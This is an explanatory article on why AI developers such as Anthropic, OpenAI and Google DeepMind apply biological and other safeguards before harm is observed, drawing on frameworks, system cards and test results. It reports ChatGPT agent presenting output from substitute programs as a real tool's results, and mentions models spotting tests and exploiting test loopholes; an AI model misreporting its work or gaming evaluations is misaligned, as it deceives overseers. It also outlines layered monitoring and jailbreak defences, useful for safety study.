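# Why AI developers impose safeguards before any harm is observed

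## What does it mean to impose safeguards before harm is observed?

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes restrict a new model, monitor its users or keep it from the public before they know of anyone it has hurt. In several cases they did not know whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI set an early example in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, a text generator. Since 2023 a dozen companies have published policies on when they will take such steps, and some governments now require these policies by law. The practice is contested because safeguards cost money, hinder some legitimate work and may guard against dangers that never arrive.

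### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The term has no settled technical meaning, but a 2025 California statute defines it as any foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

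Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests.

Deployment safeguards make a model harder to misuse, and security safeguards make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of both in plans from October 2024 that it keeps on its safety policy web page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans describe four layers of deployment safeguard. Access controls fit the protection to the customer, so that a vetted partner doing safety tests can have looser settings than the public. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check each request and score the answer while the main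 model is still producing it. A slower monitoring system might use a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, staff look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the other layers, and fix the weaknesses they exploit. For security, Anthropic planned to end standing high-level access to the weights. An employee would need a justification, a colleague's approval and a hardware key to get temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

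The two sorts of safeguard depend on each other, since a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Safeguards can also begin before a public release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, they start during research, when staff contain a model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). They continue while the company's employees use the model, and only then extend to outside customers.

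### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Its central promise is that the developer will put stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold.

The biology section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold that a model reaches if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. The difference is usually called uplift, and a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 provides none.

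Once a model crosses this threshold, OpenAI requires its High standard of security for the weights. It also requires safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard before anyone outside the company can use the model. A further threshold, "Critical", applies among other cases to a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do in each case, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

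The High threshold concerns only what a model could help someone do, and doesn't require an attack, an attempted attack or a victim. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track also concern possible harm. The harm must be severe, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be immediate or beyond remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that people cannot yet cause it at that scale or cost, or with those skills, using existing tools. A developer that applied these criteria and then waited for such harm to occur would be waiting for something it had defined as not yet possible. In a footnote, OpenAI allows for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Two other criteria limit which possible harms qualify, because OpenAI must be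 able to trace a causal path to the harm and measure the capability in question.

Other companies define their thresholds slightly differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the wordings in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's threshold at the time depended on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind measured the added harm against a world without generative AI. The baseline matters because if developers compared each model only with last year's tools, small increases could add up to a large danger without any model crossing a threshold.

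### Three kinds of evidence

A developer that wanted evidence before imposing safeguards could wait for any of three kinds. The first is proof that the model can do something dangerous, which comes from tests and from trials that compare people working with and without the model. The second is signs of attempted misuse, which come from monitoring accounts and investigating suspicious ones. The third is evidence that misuse has hurt someone.

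These need not appear in that order. People try to misuse models that are too weak to help them, and a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has yet thought to exploit. Someone may also be harmed without the developer learning that its model played a part.

In this debate, acting "before harm" means acting before anyone has suffered the kind of harm that a safeguard is meant to prevent. AI may already have caused other kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine AI companies, describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Safety frameworks, however, mostly address disasters on the scale of a biological attack.

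Developers have often imposed safeguards before establishing whether a model could perform the dangerous task. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an international scientific review of AI safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025. Their tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Precautionary activation means switching on a threshold's safeguards despite this uncertainty. The best-known instance is Anthropic's treatment of its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

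In cybersecurity, there was evidence of misuse even then. The main review, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real operations. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) described once-hypothetical risks as documented concerns, because models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer that restricts a model's hacking skills today can therefore cite real incidents. Restricting a model's help with biology in 2025 is much harder to defend, because the developer could cite only a test that had not ruled out the risk.

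### From GPT-2 to safety frameworks

OpenAI made its GPT-2 decision before this vocabulary was in common use. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and found that it could write coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a much smaller version instead. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which makes a case for release, quotes a fuller statement of the concern, that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

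OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this left time between releases to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, when a version with 774 million weights was already public, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model of about 1.5 billion within a few months, but that misuse of the smaller one could change the plan. It released the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the first announcement (Synced, 2019). OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves.

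OpenAI held back the largest model as a precaution, because it feared harm, but with the smaller ones it followed the "observe and mitigate" approach of releasing a technology in stages and fixing harms as they appear. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach as a way to create a precedent for research with higher stakes. The outcome does not settle their disagreement. Nine months with little apparent harm from the smaller models is some evidence against the original fear, but it does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest model immediately.

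OpenAI had published no rule in advance about what would justify withholding or releasing a model. Safety frameworks were an attempt to provide one. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. The policy set out a series of "AI Safety Levels" that required stricter safeguards as capabilities rose. Anthropic defined the lower levels and left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more. When it announced the policy's third version in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an attempt to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written" that could emerge quickly as the technology advanced.

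Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy its framework, and they did. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects and dates every public version of these documents, lists OpenAI's first framework as 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind's as 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and METR counts four more that have joined them since.

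Twelve companies had published a framework as of September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of them joined the list in February 2025, and no company has joined since. Bengio and colleagues say that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but Zhu's dates suggest the number was nearer ten, because the American start-up Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver had no version from that year.

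The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework, and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) among the companies that had not yet kept their Seoul promise. The count of twelve also leaves out a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the second edition of that framework, from July 2026, in its references.

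Since January 2026, California has required a framework from any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The European Union asks the same of companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A published framework can still promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies also revise their promises, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Zhu traced 306 significant changes to existing commitments across seven companies and judged that three-quarters of them weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.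 The exact share is uncertain because AI models did much of the sorting and no second person checked it independently, but the overall direction was the same when other models repeated the work.

### The reasons developers give

Developers offer four reasons for acting before the evidence is conclusive. Safeguards take time to build and test, so a company that starts only when a danger appears will have nothing ready. Once outsiders have a copy of a model's weights, through release or theft, the developer cannot recover it. Capabilities can jump from one generation of models to the next, so a harmless model is only weak evidence that its successor will be harmless. Finally, conclusive evidence may arrive too late to help, either because studies are slow or because nothing short of a disaster would provide it.

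## What did developers know when they acted early?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind switched on safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution in 2025. At the time, they had fairly good evidence that their models were improving at relevant tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether this would help anyone succeed in a laboratory. All three have published much of what they measured beforehand.

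### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. All its earlier models had the baseline ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

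The decision goes back to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic found far enough below the threshold to release with baseline protections. But the model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in making a weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. After the launch, the company decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. Whatever that model scored, Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them and expected to need practice in refining them.

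Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A rule-in test is harder to pass, and a model that passes has probably crossed the threshold for that ability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and typically need trials with people.

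Anthropic ran one such trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Anthropic considered a multiple of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought 5 or more would add significant risk.

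| Test | Low-concern result | High-concern result | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, multiple of internet-only score | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1, five attempts | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, five attempts | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | none stated | 27 or more | 17 | 17 |

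In the planning trial, Opus 4 came in under Anthropic's own limit for acceptable risk, but the company judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That seems reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 points for the average scores of both the internet group and the Opus 4 group, so a repeat could easily have produced a multiple above the limit of 2.8.

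Results on the other tests were mixed. In the virology tasks, Opus 4 had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus, and it exceeded the threshold for high concern on one of the tasks. On the weapons questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable.

Anthropic also relied on red-teamers, specialists who probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and noted that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Several outside partners reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But Deloitte's staff saw both models make critical errors that would have stopped many attackers in practice. Every participant in the planning trial also ran into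 at least one critical failure.

Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. It also didn't know how uplift on a test would carry over to the real world, so it estimated this with a probabilistic model. It had funded longer studies of both questions. In the meantime, it wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold, and that it could not clearly rule this out.

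Anthropic switched on classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It backed them with slower monitoring of conversations and a bounty for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. It aimed these measures at extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, rather than at single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. This limit gives the systems time to detect the theft of something as large as a model.

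Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust these safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It described the early activation as a precaution that its policy allowed. But the same announcement gives a stricter rule, under which a model needs the higher standard if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had to apply the higher standard once its tests had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below.

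### The model that Anthropic cleared

Anthropic did not apply its precaution to every new model. It released Sonnet 4 with the baseline protections. Sonnet 4's multiple in the planning trial was 1.70, close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53, and Deloitte's red-teamers found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4.

The two models differed less clearly than their different treatment suggests. Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's method called for further evaluation. The planning trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Both models had scored in an uncertain range on at least one measure, and Anthropic distinguished between them by weighing all the results together, including the experts' impressions.

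*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Ho and Berg wrote it for the research group Epoch AI a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its safeguards.

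These two conclusions are compatible because a model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, while one that does well might be useful or might only be good at answering questions. Written tests don't measure the physical skills people learn by doing or the difficulty of getting access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics might be overstating the importance of both, but that settling the matter would probably require physical trials.

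Ho and Berg also found the planning trial hard to interpret. With an internet-only score of 25%, a fivefold improvement would mean 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic had published neither the range of the scale nor the grading rubric. Some of this secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but Ho and Berg doubted that it explained every omission, and said that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' results.

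They added that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, because safeguards are a burden. If so, Anthropic's admission that Opus 4 might be dangerous deserves more trust than its finding that Sonnet 4 was not. But a company can also gain attention by calling its product dangerously powerful.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in its framework, which concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. It did not yet have a model at that level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected some successors to o3, its reasoning model at the time, to reach the threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, he said the company was less worried about entirely new pathogens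 than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding what level of safeguards was sufficient. A company must still decide how much evidence of a model's abilities it should have before it acts. OpenAI said its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It also acknowledged that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. It was planning laboratory studies with novices, but chose to prepare safeguards in the meantime because the stakes were high.

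By then, OpenAI had put early versions of the safeguards on several models, including o3, that it believed were below the threshold. This gave it a chance to improve the automated systems and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. These safeguards were more precautionary than those on Opus 4, because OpenAI had concluded that o3 was below the threshold, rather than merely failing to establish that it was dangerous.

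A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution and says the company did not have "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm.

The agent made small gains on some tests and none on others. It did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, although every model tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored higher than the other models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. None of the models matched the experts' consensus answers on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how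 that people rarely write down.

The clearest improvement came on tasks that required searching many sources. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave the agent ten questions that required finding obscure publications and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It also got partway through a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by evading a safety check, and avoided an error that earlier models had made. In another task, it failed to run a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

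OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each testing a version of the agent without its usual refusals. They thought it could significantly help some users, particularly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced people, they thought, would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months. The strongest evidence of uplift therefore concerned people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's threshold, though the experts also worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. The company's list of biology tests for the agent included no controlled trial with novices, so it had not directly measured the uplift to novices that its threshold describes.

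OpenAI based its decision on the combined effect of small gains. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and the company argued that gains that looked minor individually could together carry a model across it. This is a good reason not to clear a model simply because it resembles the last one, but it also means that OpenAI could not point to any particular result that had changed its mind.

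In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a biosecurity consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the safeguards OpenAI activated. OpenAI sorted biological content into three levels. It blocked requests for direct help with weapons, gave only general answers where information had both legitimate and dangerous uses, and left basic science unrestricted. It enforced this by training the model to refuse, checking conversations automatically, having people and software look for violations, and patching weaknesses as they appeared. Staff could suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact the police. OpenAI believed that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which would give it time to notice a pattern. Teran praises the decision to act without definitive evidence, but says the real test will be how the protections perform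 in practice.

OpenAI went on to treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High capability in the same way.

### Google DeepMind's change of mind

A model reaches Google DeepMind's first CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that may be getting close. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company at first could not rule out that it had also reached the main one. After further analysis, the company concluded that the model had not.

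This is the only one of the three cases in which the developer later announced that it had resolved its doubt about the model, which shows that "cannot rule out" can be a temporary finding. Google DeepMind still kept its safeguards. In November 2025 it reported that its next leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even reached the alert threshold for CBRN, but that it would continue to "take a precautionary approach and deploy mitigations".

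The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro was mostly reassuring. Its answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that someone with modest resources would need. Outside testers found that it could save time for people with technical training but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial of an earlier Gemini model with novices.

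Part of the change may have come from the revised framework, though. The company had updated it in September 2025 and described the new definitions as sharper and focused on the most critical threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology, so it seems unlikely that the newer model was less capable in biology than the one that had set off the alert. The company's explanation is that the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but the revision makes the two findings hard to compare.

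### The position in 2026

OpenAI still relies on precaution. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the company treated its new model as High capability in biology because it had passed the indicative mark on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. For example, Astra scored 56% on virology problems, above the mark of 31%, which is roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile.

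One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on the test of tacit knowledge, short of the 80% mark, but it declined to answer many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on what the model might know, and this raised the score to 90%. The company also thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to show differences between models. It adds that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

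Anthropic has moved closer to saying that its models have crossed the threshold, but its wording varies. Its threshold, now called CB-1, covers much the same ability as the 2025 version but counts only help with known chemical or biological weapons. Discussing Claude Mythos 5.1 on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. It has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the ability, and does the same with Mythos 5.1 because that model is broadly more capable. Anthropic is firmer in the model's system card, where it writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though it holds that judgement "with some uncertainty".

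The safeguards have spread to cheaper models. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, with the same biological safeguards as the larger Claude Opus 5. It assessed Haiku's biological capabilities using only automated tests, without experts or trial participants. In 2025 it had cleared a mid-range model after much more elaborate testing.

Anthropic is now also uncertain about a second threshold, CB-2, which concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later judged that CB-2 had not been crossed by Mythos 5.1 either, in which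 expert red-teamers found weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Even so, it restricts access to some advanced biology research on its most capable general-release models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run more studies with people and commission independent risk assessments.

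### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

A developer that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger takes on the burden of proving its model safe. It therefore applies them when its tests are inconclusive, whereas a developer that waited for proof of danger would leave the model unrestricted. Tests of the best models of 2025 were inconclusive, so whether those models received safeguards depended more on the choice of standard than on any test score.

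Some companies adopted the first standard more formally than others. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Google DeepMind has an official category for models when it cannot rule out that they have reached a threshold, and it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. OpenAI said it chose to be cautious with ChatGPT agent, and for Astra it relied on marks that it calls indicative.

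In practice, the companies have used low test scores to clear models. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any model, since no test can prove that a model will never help an attacker. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 and was confident that Opus 4 was below the next threshold up, which then concerned help to state weapons programmes. OpenAI placed Astra below its Critical threshold in biology after the model fell short on all four current tests for that level.

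Developers can use a test to show that a model doesn't need safeguards only while the test is hard enough for models to fail. Once models routinely beat experts on it, the safeguards stay on until someone devises a better test. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that new evidence could change their conclusions, but neither said what result would be enough. A critic could fairly say that the safeguards have been provisional in name only. But the models have kept improving since 2025, so keeping the safeguards on doesn't by itself show that the companies are ignoring the evidence.

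Anthropic has also applied the standard differently at different levels. In 2025, it applied the full set of safeguards for the lower threshold because it was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed it. In 2026, it was openly unsure about the higher threshold, CB-2, but still concluded that its models were below it, and added some restrictions anyway. That may be a sensible response to moderate doubt, but it is a more flexible rule than the one Anthropic stated when it released Opus 4.

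In cybersecurity, a developer can move from suspicion to a firm finding. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities under its framework. By the time it released Astra that September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. In testing, Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in working attacks. A developer can run this kind of test safely by letting a model attack a copy of a real program on an isolated computer and seeing whether the attack succeeds. Evidence in biology has to come from written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work, because a developer cannot ask novices to make a real biological weapon.

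## Why not wait for conclusive evidence?

The developers that switched on biological safeguards in 2025 say they did not wait for better evidence because some harms are too severe to learn from after the fact, and because studies of AI models take so long that the models have changed before the results appear. The severity of a biological attack is a good reason to act before one happens, but a weaker reason to act before a laboratory trial is finished, since the trial hurts nobody. The case against waiting for trials therefore depends on how slow and inconclusive they are.

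### The evidence dilemma

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned an international scientific review of general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent AI advances without much scientific evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make it too late to reduce the risk, for instance if capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

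In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues warn more strongly about acting early, saying that early measures might do harm as well as fail, and that ineffective ones might become entrenched. They still warn, much as before, that waiting can leave society vulnerable to serious harm. They add that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

The 2025 edition had this problem itself, since part of it was out of date before publication. Ninety-six experts spent about a year on the review and stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note saying that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks from the model.

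Both editions describe what policymakers could lose by acting early and by waiting, but neither says which loss is greater or recommends a policy. A developer that cites the dilemma as a reason for safeguards must therefore add its own premise that, for this danger, acting too late would be worse than acting wrongly.

A developer can remove a filter faster than a legislature can repeal a law, so it has less reason to fear entrenching a mistake, although the safeguards of 2025 have proved fairly durable. But a developer is unelected and holds most of the evidence about its own models.

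Bengio suggests that early warning systems and risk management frameworks may ease the dilemma. With a safety framework, a company doesn't have to argue about each model from scratch, but it still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Google DeepMind's argument for precaution

Google DeepMind has set out the missing premise in more detail than its competitors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how the company plans to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

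The case against precaution is that the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast, and premature safety measures can often backfire by reducing its benefits without reducing its harms. One example given is airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits and did not make flying more dangerous. It is not a very good example, because American deregulation mainly removed controls on fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. But the general point is reasonable, since people who cannot predict how a technology will cause harm will often guard against the wrong thing.

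For most risks, Shah and colleagues therefore recommend some precautions but expect most progress to come from the "observe and mitigate" strategy, which OpenAI had followed with the smaller versions of GPT-2. At each stage of a release, the developer looks for harm through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws, then adds stricter measures to address the problems it finds.

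Some argue that waiting for conclusive evidence fails when a single incident could "significantly harm humanity". They compare the problem to a worry during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not test a bomb to find out, so they had to rule out the danger by theoretical analysis first.

Acting on limited evidence also has risks. Shah and colleagues accept that such measures are more likely to be counterproductive, and that researchers may spend time on protections that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. As a compromise, they work now on risks that could arise from foreseeable improvements in AI, and defer more speculative ones until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. They think this delay is acceptable because capabilities do not usually jump far without a matching increase in computing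 power and research effort.

The argument depends on distinguishing severe harms from other harms, and foreseeable risks from speculative ones. Google DeepMind defines severity only vaguely. It excludes harms that happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, and includes the permanent destruction of humanity. Shah and colleagues write that society, not their company, should decide the cases in between. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be one of those cases, and Google DeepMind cannot leave that decision to society when it has a model to release. OpenAI, by contrast, gives numbers for what it counts as severe.

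Excluding frequent harms from the case for early safeguards makes more sense if the test is whether a developer can accept the first case and learn from it. Harms that occur regularly provide the evidence that "observe and mitigate" needs, although even small ones can add up to a large toll. A rare catastrophe would provide that evidence only once, and only after causing damage that nobody would accept.

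The Manhattan Project physicists had a theory that let them calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no comparable theory connecting a model's answers on a virology test to a stranger's chances of making a weapon. The comparison still supports looking for an answer before taking the risk, though developers may not be able to find one.

The approach that Shah and colleagues describe is less precautionary than their argument about severe harm might suggest. Google DeepMind would test each model for dangerous capabilities and introduce safeguards against misuse only if it found such capabilities, though it would not wait for evidence of harm. It would prepare the safeguards earlier, based on forecasts. Later that year, the company went further by keeping safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro despite concluding that the model was below its alert threshold.

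The distinction between foreseeable and speculative risks is clearer but can quickly go out of date. Google DeepMind counts misuse as foreseeable, partly because an AI system has already found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software. The company also plans for AI systems that do the same kind of AI research as people, but defers risks from systems that edit their own weights and from superintelligence.

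Shah and colleagues also defer addressing "goal drift", in which a powerful model revises its picture of the world while reasoning about a problem and ends up with different goals. They do so partly because models were still poor at learning new skills on the fly, and they cite ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for AI. But o3 had made its breakthrough on that test a few months earlier. The company said it would keep watching for progress in this area. The o3 result shows that a developer has to recheck its reasons for deferring a risk almost as often as it releases a model, although one benchmark does not show that goal drift is close.

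This is a strong argument against waiting for a catastrophe, but it does not settle whether a developer should wait for a trial that uses harmless materials to measure how much its model helps people in a laboratory.

### Trials with novices in the laboratory

Developers want such trials because quicker tests are no longer informative enough. In a 2026 METR post on the lessons of one trial, Luca Righetti writes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scores that high are hard to interpret because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

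Test scores often seem to overstate a model's practical value because tests leave out much of the difficulty of real work. But models have become better at distinguishing tests from actual use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so testing could also miss a dangerous capability.

The first trials in "wet" laboratories, where people handle cells and chemicals, were too small to show whether AI helps people do such work. Anthropic ran one with eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker molecule. Those with AI tended to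 do better, but with so few people this could easily have been chance.

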